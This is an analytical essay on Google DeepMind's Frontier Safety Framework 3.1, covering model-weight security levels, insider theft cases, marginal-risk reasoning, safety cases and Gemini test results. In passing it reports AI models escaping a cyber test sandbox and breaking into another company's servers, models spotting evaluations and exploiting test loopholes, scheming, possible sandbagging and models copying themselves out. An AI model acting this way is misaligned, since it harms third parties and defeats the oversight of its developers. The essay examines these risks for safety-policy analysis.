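On 20 August, the trial judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer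 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that he is appealing his conviction.

To avoid detection, Ding copied material into the Apple Notes app, converted it to PDF files and uploaded those, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Google apparently noticed only in December 2023, about 19 months after the uploads began. Model weights would be very hard to steal this way. RAND estimated that frontier models were already terabytes in size in 2024, and it argues that such large files make theft easier to monitor and prevent.

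Some measures in level 2+ would have been more useful against Ding than others. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing relevant, because prosecutors said that he joined in 2019 and began stealing three years later, while a Chinese start-up was courting him. An insider risk team might have caught him much earlier by comparing his badge records with his travel and uploads. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said that he hid his ties to two Chinese companies from Google, and that an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look as though he was at the office.

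Blocking the uploads would have been the most direct defence, but Google lists measures to stop data from leaving under level 3, not level 2+. The thefts took place before Google published any edition of the framework, so they are not evidence of how well either level works.

The case also shows that it can be hard to separate state from non-state attackers, as Google does when it defines level 2+. A jury and a judge heard the same evidence and disagreed about whether Ding had knowingly served a government. Google would have even less information while a theft was under way. An insider may be working for personal gain, for a company or for a state, and a state that recruits an employee gains that person's access. Defences against insiders therefore have to work regardless of whom the insider is working for.

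#### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

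OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was trying to record what executives said in meetings. It is unclear what, if anything, the device captured. The News' *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that it had been in place for only about two days and that its stored data was encrypted. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

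A microphone can pick up ideas that help a rival build a better model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable research insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They consider eavesdropping a major threat to know-how, but usually only one step in a much longer operation to steal a model's weights, which a microphone can't copy. An attacker might, for example, learn from a meeting who has access to the weights.

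The measures Google gives as examples for level 2+ would provide only partial protection in this case. The complaint says the engineer had no authority to use the conference room or attend meetings there, so background checks limited to people with sensitive access might not have covered him. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device because a specialist team was searching the room for surveillance equipment. RAND's SL3 benchmark for the physical protection of weights includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, but Google's examples for level 2+ do not.

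## Why level 2+ for these three risks and more for AI research?

Google DeepMind gives a short rationale for each security level it recommends. Together, the rationales cover how much damage a stolen model could do, who might steal it, how well society could defend itself, and how much innovation would slow under tighter security. The table restates them in plainer words.

| Critical level | Security level | Why theft would matter | Why Google does not ask for more |
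|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people who gain most from the model are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Cyber | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm, and more security would slow innovation |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | No separate reason given | Harm develops more slowly, society can defend itself, and more security would slow innovation |
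| ML R&D acceleration | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with long-lasting effects | The speed-up comes from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| ML R&D automation | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models | No reason given |

For the three misuse risks, Google explains why it stops at level 2+, but not why level 2 is no longer enough. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind used almost exactly the same reasoning to justify level 2. The one notable addition is that the CBRN rationale now mentions unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft and leaks. Google refers to insiders and criminal syndicates only in the CBRN rationale, where it is arguing against higher security. It doesn't explain in any of the three rationales why it now recommends extra protection against these groups.

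### CBRN: the thief and the user may be different people

Google's argument for CBRN has three premises:

1. Some CBRN attacks are hard to defend against, so a stolen model could do great damage.
2. The people who would gain most from the model's help have low to medium resources.
3. Such people are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group, RAND's class for criminal syndicates and insiders.

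Google's conclusion that it need not recommend a higher level only follows if the people in the second premise have to steal the weights themselves. A criminal group could steal them and sell copies, or a resentful employee could post them online. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can remove published weights, which stops many casual users. A determined group could still get a copy elsewhere.

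A rough formula shows how much this matters:

chance that a weak group gets the weights ≈ chance that it steals them + (chance that a capable thief steals them × chance that the thief passes them on)

Suppose a weak group has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, while a capable thief has a 5% chance and would pass them on to the group one time in five. The group then has a 1% chance of getting the weights through the thief, ten times its chance of stealing them directly. These figures are invented, but the indirect route will be the larger risk whenever capable thieves are much more likely to succeed and sometimes share what they steal.

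The third premise is also getting weaker if, as Nevo warned, AI increasingly strengthens attackers with few resources.

Google's recommendation is better than its argument for it, because the extra measures in level 2+ target the insiders and criminals who might pass the weights on. A weak group would also need expensive hardware to run a frontier model, although it could rent it or pay someone else to run the model. The remaining gap is theft by a state, which would have good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself but might not guard its copy as well as Google guarded the original.

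### Cyber: defenders need a head start

Google accepts that states may want a model with strong cyber abilities, but recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop them. Google relies on defenders using AI to find and fix weaknesses, and on society adapting.

Some evidence supports this. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google says the model can find, confirm and patch critical software flaws on its own, and it is giving trusted defenders a version without the usual cyber restrictions. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that early testers found a flaw that other advanced models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

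But attackers have become faster too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how AI companies protect their models, says the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. According to The Standard, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. A thief with a model like that might need little expertise to carry out a complete attack.

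Defenders also have more to do than attackers. In the hospital case, defenders had to find the flaw, write a fix and get it installed at every hospital, perhaps on machines that staff can't easily switch off, whereas an attacker needs only one hospital without the fix.

Google gave Argon to defenders first so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. If someone steals the weights before this early access ends, the defenders lose much of their head start. So Google can't simply substitute automated defence for security, because the defence works best while the weights are secure.

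The argument is still reasonable for software that updates itself within hours, such as a web browser, but much weaker for hospitals, factories and other places where repairs take months.

### Manipulation: slow harm still has to be noticed

Google says that harm from manipulation would develop at a "lower velocity" and that society has workable defences. A propaganda campaign does usually take longer than a cyberattack, so journalists, platforms and election officials may have time to respond.

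But they can only respond to a campaign they have noticed. If the manipulator uses Gemini through Google's service, Google may see the pattern in its logs. If the manipulator runs stolen weights, Google has no such logs, and the first sign may be a change in public opinion that nobody can trace. A response can also come too late to prevent the harm, for example if a campaign builds slowly for six months before an election and the response comes a week after the vote.

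Google offers no evidence of how well social defences work against a highly manipulative model. Google calls this critical level exploratory, so the security recommendation is probably best read as provisional too.

### Why AI research gets levels 3 and 4

A model that can do AI research could help a thief build other models, including ones that reach the CBRN or cyber levels. Google DeepMind said in its post on version 2.0 that the uncontrolled spread of AI research abilities could make it much harder for society to manage rapid AI progress. Defenders would have to prepare for both the stolen model and whatever the thief built with it.

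Google recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of a research team, because someone with enough computing power could use it to quickly develop much more powerful capabilities. This could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence against the resulting systems. Full automation is the only critical level for which Google says exceptional security is worth having even if it substantially hinders innovation.

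Google recommends level 3 for a model that has merely sped up AI progress. It expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so someone who stole the weights alone would get only part of the benefit.

This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the CBRN argument, in which Google matches security to the people who would gain most from a stolen model. Organisations with a lot of computing power, such as large companies and states, would gain most from an AI research model, and RAND's SL3 is not meant to stop states. By the CBRN reasoning, the acceleration level should therefore have level 4 as well. A capable thief might also take the software that connects the models to one another, or already have something similar.

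The case for level 4 could equally support level 5, RAND's level for defending against top-priority operations by the most capable states. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for some of those states. Google doesn't recommend level 5 for any model and doesn't explain why. It may think nobody yet knows how to reach that level, as some of RAND's experts did.

Security in this area must also stop a model from copying itself out of Google's systems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that RAND's scale was not designed for ML R&D risks, but uses it as the most helpful reference available. RAND's classes describe human attackers with budgets and deadlines, so it isn't obvious where a model already running inside the company would fit.

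Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some of the work is becoming automated. That suggests level 3 is not yet needed. But Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that building this kind of security would take time, so it must start before a model crosses the threshold.

### Is level 2+ enough against states?

Google doesn't claim that level 2+ would stop a state, which on RAND's scale takes SL4 or SL5.

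*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies need more protection now, at least for the riskiest models they use internally. It proposes security able to defeat OC4 attackers, the leading state-sponsored groups, for models that pose more risk than a company's best public model. Some internal models have no built-in refusals, because safety researchers need to see what a model can do without them. Others have had extra training to bring out dangerous abilities. Someone who stole one of these models would not have to remove the safeguards.

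The essay estimates that frontier companies already have security roughly equivalent to SL3. If that is true of Google, its published minimum for the three misuse risks is below the security it already has, and raising the minimum to 3 should require little extra work. However, the estimate is hard to reconcile with other evidence in the essay. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Google's rival Anthropic. The essay treats this and other recent lapses at Anthropic as signs of low baseline security.

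Another problem with setting security one risk at a time is that a thief takes the whole model, and may do so for reasons unrelated to the risk that worries Google. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a foreign adversary could erase what may be years of technological advantage by stealing weights. A state with little need of help with weapons might still steal Gemini to help its own AI industry, and it would get the CBRN and cyber abilities too.

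Google's best defence is that stopping states is extremely difficult, and a recommendation no company could follow would achieve little. *AI Security Priorities* calls protection against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and researchers are still working on the necessary tools. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to help systems move from SL3 to SL4 by making covert theft take days or years rather than the minutes or hours it might take now.

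The difficulty of stronger security can't alone justify stopping at level 2+, since Google recommends level 4 for research automation and level 3 lies between them. The choice looks weakest for cyber, where Google itself says states are likely to want the model, and where the automated defence it relies on has to keep pace with automated attacks.

### What stronger security costs

Google mentions costs to innovation in four of its five rationales, all except CBRN, but never estimates them. The costs are partly financial, but much of the concern is about researchers' time. A researcher who wants to examine a model's weights might need a colleague's approval, have to use a restricted tool, or be unable to install new software on an isolated network. Each delay is small, but the delays can add up because researchers may run many experiments in a week.

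Suppose security precautions take 20 minutes a day from each of 500 researchers. Together they lose about 167 hours a day, equal to the working day of about 21 people. A company might accept that loss to prevent a catastrophic theft, but it would be less willing if it thought a rival would skip the same precautions and overtake it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for much stronger protection, but warns that proposals that ignore these drawbacks will lead to more inertia. It recommends that companies ask staff how new controls would affect their work. Applying the strictest controls to the riskiest internal models first would limit the disruption and let a company test those controls before extending them. The essay also suggests that these highly valued companies invest in better security tools, which could reduce the conflict between security and speed.

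Without an estimate from Google, we cannot tell whether moving from level 2+ to level 3 would slow its research by 1% or 20%. This uncertainty matters most for cyber and manipulation, where slower research is an explicit part of the case against higher security.

### Why Google wants the whole field to act

Google DeepMind says its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier AI field applies them. In 2025 it called this a "collective-action problem", meaning that each company pays for its own security while the benefit depends on what the others do.

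Suppose, for example, that five developers have equally dangerous models, and each developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. Strong security would cut a developer's risk to 1%.

| Who adopts strong security | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| One developer | 35% |
| All five | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. But a thief who found one company well protected would probably try another, so a single developer's efforts might help even less.

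The argument is much weaker for a developer that is ahead of the others. If only Google had a model that could automate AI research, thieves couldn't get an equivalent elsewhere, so Google's security would matter a great deal whatever its rivals did. "Only effective" is too strong even in the example, where one careful developer reduces the risk by six percentage points.

It could also give everyone an excuse to wait. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let standards weaken across companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a joint commitment, written into each company's safety policy, to prevent this.

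The companies have taken a small step in that direction. The day before Google announced Argon, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as participants and describes a pledge to strengthen internal controls, monitoring and detection. The pledge is less specific than a shared security level for weights. The list omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that publish the weights of powerful models.

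### When Google may apply less security

Google might lower a recommended level if, for example, a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the model's weights openly outweigh the risks. Both examples also apply to the ML R&D levels.

#### Comparable public models

If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a thief gains little by stealing Gemini, and Google would be paying for security that protects almost nobody. This argument is reasonable, within limits, and applies most clearly when the other model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights.

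The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Google said in October that it could not rule out Argon approaching the critical levels for CBRN and cyber. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with general abilities similar to Argon's could appear before October 2027, and Google might then have grounds to lower its recommendation.

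General benchmarks are a poor guide to this decision. An open-weight developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so its model might match Gemini at programming but give much less help with a biological weapon. Google would need to compare the dangerous abilities directly, and the framework doesn't define how large a difference would be "meaningful."

Repeated comparisons could also let the total risk grow. Each new release might seem acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one.

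Another passage in the framework gives Google more discretion when deciding whether to accept a model's risk. Google may consider its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks, even if those models aren't publicly available. Two companies with equally weak security could each cite the other to justify it, even though a thief would still have to break into one of them to get such a model. Version 3.1 also lets Google base the judgement on "mitigations already in place", a phrase absent from the same passage in version 3.0.

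If open-weight models do catch up within a year, security at Google mainly delays access to dangerous abilities. That delay is very useful for cyber, because defenders can repair a lot of software in a few months. It is less useful for CBRN if, as Google says, some defences are hard to build at all. The delay would still prevent attacks while it lasted, but protection beyond that would require open-weight developers to hold back dangerous abilities as well.

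#### Benefits of open release

Publishing a model's weights is effectively a decision not to secure them against theft or copying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open weights let outside researchers study a model, help people adapt it to neglected languages, and allow users to keep sensitive data on their own machines. It says these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

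Google's exception covers models that have reached a critical level, which by definition could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, so the case for releasing one would have to be much stronger. Such a case is easiest to imagine for cyber, especially if a similar model were already public, because open access would help defenders as well as attackers. For CBRN it is very hard to imagine, because Google itself argues that a leak could be highly damaging, and publishing the weights would have the same effect.

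## What must happen before a model that reaches a level is released?

Securing the weights doesn't stop people from misusing a model through Google's own apps, so Google also sets conditions for release. Google DeepMind describes five stages: it identifies the risks, tests what a model could do without safeguards, adds protection, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. In practice the stages overlap, and Google works through them on several versions of a model, before and after release, while it keeps improving and retesting the safeguards.

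### Identifying and measuring the risk

Google identifies risks through ongoing research that carries over from one model to the next. It considers what its models can do, how they tend to behave and what tools they have, along with outside research, to decide which risks could become significant or severe. It has developed specific scenarios for each of the framework's four risk areas.

This stage does not cover every risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's 2025 categories left out harm from a model's mistakes and harm from combined risks, such as a person misusing a model that also has aims of its own. Version 3.1 has no threshold for either.

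Google then carries out an inherent risk assessment, which measures the danger before safeguards are applied. A new frontier model needs a full capability assessment before its first release outside the company. The core of this assessment is a set of early warning evaluations, tests based on Google's risk scenarios. In a cyber scenario, for example, testers might ask the model to break into a practice network. They give the model suitable software and extra computing time, because real attackers would probably do the same and a test without them could make the model look less capable than it is. Google also draws on expert judgement, outside tests and evidence from models already in use.

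A low test score isn't always reassuring. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Google may skip the full assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers. In that case, the people responsible must judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a level, and they need a safety case if that level could be a critical one. This exception is sensible because Google has to plan as if the model were dangerous until it has tested it.

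### When a new version needs a fresh assessment

Developers often update a model several times after its first release. After another round of training, Google typically makes a quicker check of the new version's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores. It does a full assessment only if the new version is materially better and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. A version that translates poetry much better would probably meet only the first condition, while one that writes much better attack code should meet both. Google may run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations to help judge the second condition.

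These judgements were disputed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing risk evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

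Version 3.0, which was in force at the time, called for a new assessment after any material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubles looks like one. Under version 3.1, Google could accept that the increase was material and still decline to run a full assessment if it believed that better puzzle-solving didn't affect its earlier reasoning about weapons or cyberattacks. That belief might well be correct, but without some testing Google would be relying on the judgement that the assessment is supposed to check.

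*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a more mechanical rule, under which developers would retest the affected parts of a system after any material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. This leaves less room for argument and would catch a model that becomes more dangerous when connected to new tools, but it would also lead to many tests that find nothing.

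### Adding safeguards and testing what remains

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google prepares a response plan, which usually adds protections. Besides refusal training, monitoring and account closures, protections against misuse can include verifying users' identities, paying outsiders who report flaws, and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

For misalignment, Google may limit what the model can access, monitor and audit its actions, and train it further to follow its developers' intentions.

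None of these is required. Google may wait until a model reaches a level to choose the safeguards, because it can't always predict what will work on future models. It does promise to assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Some risk nearly always remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, compares frontier AI to a nuclear plant, where people must decide what chance of a radiological spill they will tolerate. It also cites work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They reported that a training method could cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer that relies on this method must decide whether it can accept the scheming that remains.

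Google hires or assigns people to attack its security systems, and it tests deployment safeguards with automated evaluations and red teams. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on what its misuse safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Both matter because a filter could resist every known jailbreak and still miss a whole category of dangerous requests.

Google also considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models, how the model might improve after the assessment, and how widely it will be available. It can lower the risk by releasing the model to a limited group first, as it did with Argon's early release to cyber defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* dates that release to 30 September 2026.

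### The conditions for accepting the risk

In the last stage, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The table shows what Google DeepMind requires in each case.

| What the model has reached | Safeguards for outside release | Security of the weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level | No further condition | No further condition | No further condition |
| A misuse level (CBRN tracked, or CBRN, cyber or manipulation critical) | Must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level; a critical level also needs a safety case | Level 2+ for a critical level, or security that Google otherwise finds adequate; for the tracked level, security that Google finds adequate | Needs adequate security, but no deployment safeguards |
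| Stealth tracked level | Must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, unless the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations | Security that Google finds adequate | High-risk uses must meet the same condition as outside release |
| ML R&D critical level | Must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, with a safety case | Level 3 or 4, or security that Google otherwise finds adequate | High-risk uses must meet the same condition as outside release, with a safety case |

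A model that reaches several levels must meet the conditions for all of them. The security condition applies even while Google is developing the model, which makes sense because a thief can steal an unreleased model too.

The exception for the stealth level is the weakest part of these rules. Google may accept a model that can evade oversight if it thinks the model is very unlikely to do so. Most evidence about a model's inclinations comes from observing its behavior, and, as with tests of its abilities, the model may behave well only while it is being watched. Google allows no such exception at the ML R&D critical levels, where a model's inclinations count as evidence but can't replace adequate safeguards.

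Google gives no figure for an "acceptable" risk in any of these cases. It says its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation."

### What a safety case adds

Models at tracked and critical levels both need a residual risk assessment, and Google considers much the same evidence for each. Only models at a critical level also need a safety case. A safety case must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, so that someone else can check each step, whereas an assessment could just list test results and give a judgement.

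Google published an example in 2025, which Barrett and colleagues later reviewed. Its main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when Google uses it internally. The argument is roughly this:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
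3. It therefore can't cause severe harm in this way.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers focused on the premises. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents to argue against the need for expert stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

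Both cases happened without anyone hiding anything. A model with access to a similar system might need to get only one bad change past ordinary checks. The comparison is inexact because these were mistakes and Google's argument concerned deliberate harm, but both cases show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through.

The reviewers also found that the test results only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities in real use. The results moderately supported the narrower claim that the model did not reliably show those abilities on Google's own tests. Google had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

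Several other parts were missing. A complete safety case should explain:

- **The harm it covers.** Google didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- **The system.** It was unclear whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
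- **The setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- **The remaining doubts.** Google listed weaknesses in its own argument but didn't estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.
- **When it expires.** Google was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, so the case needed to say what evidence would invalidate it.

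Six people spent about four person-months in total on the review, with little contact with Google. They applied the standards for a real release decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google had used the document for one. They praised the document's clear structure and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities. A model at a critical level has them by definition, so the safety case that version 3.1 requires must instead show that safeguards, or other facts about the release, keep the risk acceptable. Stealth now has only a tracked level, so a model that reached it and nothing higher would not need a safety case.

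### Comparing the risk with rivals' models

Google can accept a model that falls short of a recommended security level if its security matches that of similar models. This could let two companies with weak security each cite the other as justification. For misuse levels, Google can also consider rivals' safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that if another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low."

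Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline without it. There is a good case for using this measure, because people carried out cyberattacks before AI existed and a developer can't be responsible for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends that limits for such risks usually refer to the increase caused by AI. It also recommends that developers express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

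Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, and using it helps keep safeguards proportionate. If an attacker can quickly get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter on Gemini may do little except frustrate honest security researchers.

A lot depends on the baseline, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines and have no shared standard. Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline when it measures uplift, and rivals' models when it decides on release.

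#### When a rival's weakness increases the total risk

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue that companies will find the comparison hard to make. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk overall. It may have only marketing material and incomplete reports to go on, and competition gives it a reason to conclude that it can relax them.

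Even if the rival's model is just as capable, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about that model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because models can have complementary strengths. For example, one might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

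The comparison works even less well for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape, whatever the first developer does. Google's rules are consistent with this, since they list rivals' safeguards as a consideration for misuse but not for the stealth level or the ML R&D levels. Google's security comparison, however, applies to all of these levels, including those for misuse.

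Williams and colleagues also point out that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for looser safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy fits accidents better than misuse, because a second unsafe airline endangers more passengers, while a second weakly protected model may only give the same attacker another option.

#### How standards could fall together

This reasoning becomes a larger problem when every company adopts it. If one developer weakens its safeguards, the others can follow, and the least careful company then sets the standard for everyone.

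Standards can also fall gradually. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. For example, if each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk could reach about 2.6 times its starting level after ten increases.

*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post, adds that a developer can always make its marginal risk look smaller by taking smaller steps. One commenter objected to the post's arithmetic with an extreme example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The total risk is about 89%. Without the third developer it would still be about 86%, so that developer adds less than three percentage points.

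The commenter was right that one developer's share of the risk can be much smaller than a third. But the example also shows why marginal risk is a poor standard for release, because each of the three developers could truthfully call its contribution small while together they create a clearly unacceptable risk.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they use marginal comparisons. Google has published no such limit. A limit would help because Google could then count a rival's model when estimating the effect of a release, but only until the total risk reached the limit.

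OpenAI's 2025 framework offers a more modest protection. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival's are weaker, and only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence of this. Google's framework doesn't require any of these steps, so Google could relax a safeguard because of a rival's model without telling anyone.

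### An example from test result to decision

Suppose Google wants to put a new frontier model, Model Y, in its public app. The figures below are invented.

Google tests Model Y without its safeguards. In the cyber scenarios, the model carries out most of an attack on a simulated company network, and experts conclude that it has reached the critical level. In the CBRN scenarios, it reaches only the tracked level. It reaches no other level.

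The cyber result calls for security level 2+. The CBRN tracked level has no numbered security recommendation, but both abilities are in the same weights, so the same protection covers them. Google must still conclude that this protection is adequate for the CBRN risk. Once the security is in place, Google's engineers can use Model Y internally without deployment safeguards against misuse.

Before the public release, Google trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters and account monitoring. Red teams find that these safeguards work well against CBRN requests, and Google judges the remaining risk acceptable. It records this judgment in a residual risk assessment and doesn't need a safety case.

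For cyber, Google does need one. Suppose that a public release without safeguards would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack, and that Google will accept an addition of 0.1 points. It could estimate the added risk like this:

added risk = 2 points × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × share of attackers without an equally good alternative

| Situation | Attempts stopped | Attackers with an equally good alternative | Added risk |
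|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguards | 90% | None | 0.2 points |
| Improved safeguards | 95% | None | 0.1 points |
| Weaker safeguards, with a rival's model available | 80% | 75% | 0.1 points |
| The same, but Google has overestimated the rival's model | 80% | 50% | 0.2 points |

The first safeguards aren't good enough. Google could improve them until they stop 95% of attempts, or initially release the model only to verified defenders. But if a rival has released a similar model with few safeguards, Google could also stay within its risk limit by stopping only 80% of attempts. Four times as many attackers would then get dangerous help from Model Y as with the 95% safeguards, and Google would be relying on its estimate that three-quarters of them could have got it elsewhere. If only half could have, the added risk would be twice what Google meant to accept.

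Suppose Google chooses the improved safeguards. In its safety case, Google claims that the release adds no more than 0.1 points, and supports this with the red-team results and an estimate of how many people will try to misuse the model. Google's internal reviewers accept the argument and approve the release. They could not have approved it if the CBRN safeguards had failed, however strong the cyber case was.

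Two months later, users start sharing a new jailbreak, and the safeguards now stop only 85% of attempts. The added risk rises to 0.3 points, so the safety case no longer holds. Google has to fix the problem and send any material change to the safety case back for review, but the framework doesn't specify whether Google must take Model Y offline in the meantime.

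## Which levels have Gemini models reached?

Google has not said outright that any Gemini model has reached a critical or tracked level, so it has had little occasion to apply its rules for models that do. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in stages in autumn 2026, came closest. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching two critical levels and one tracked level. Earlier models had crossed only alert thresholds, which are set just below the critical levels.

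The table uses the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of data sheets for its models. For several models, Google relied on the results of an earlier model instead of running a full set of tests.

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Its own tests | No critical level; cyber alert threshold crossed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Results for 3 Pro | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
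| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own tests | No critical level; cyber alert threshold crossed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own tests | No tracked or critical level; CBRN and cyber alert thresholds crossed |
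| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Results for 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Its own tests | May be approaching two critical levels and one tracked level |

### Cyber warnings in the Gemini 3 series

Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* notes, but it crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google therefore ran extra cyber tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model had stronger cyber abilities and crossed the same alert threshold, but it couldn't give attackers as much help as the critical level requires. This result comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to technology companies' documents.

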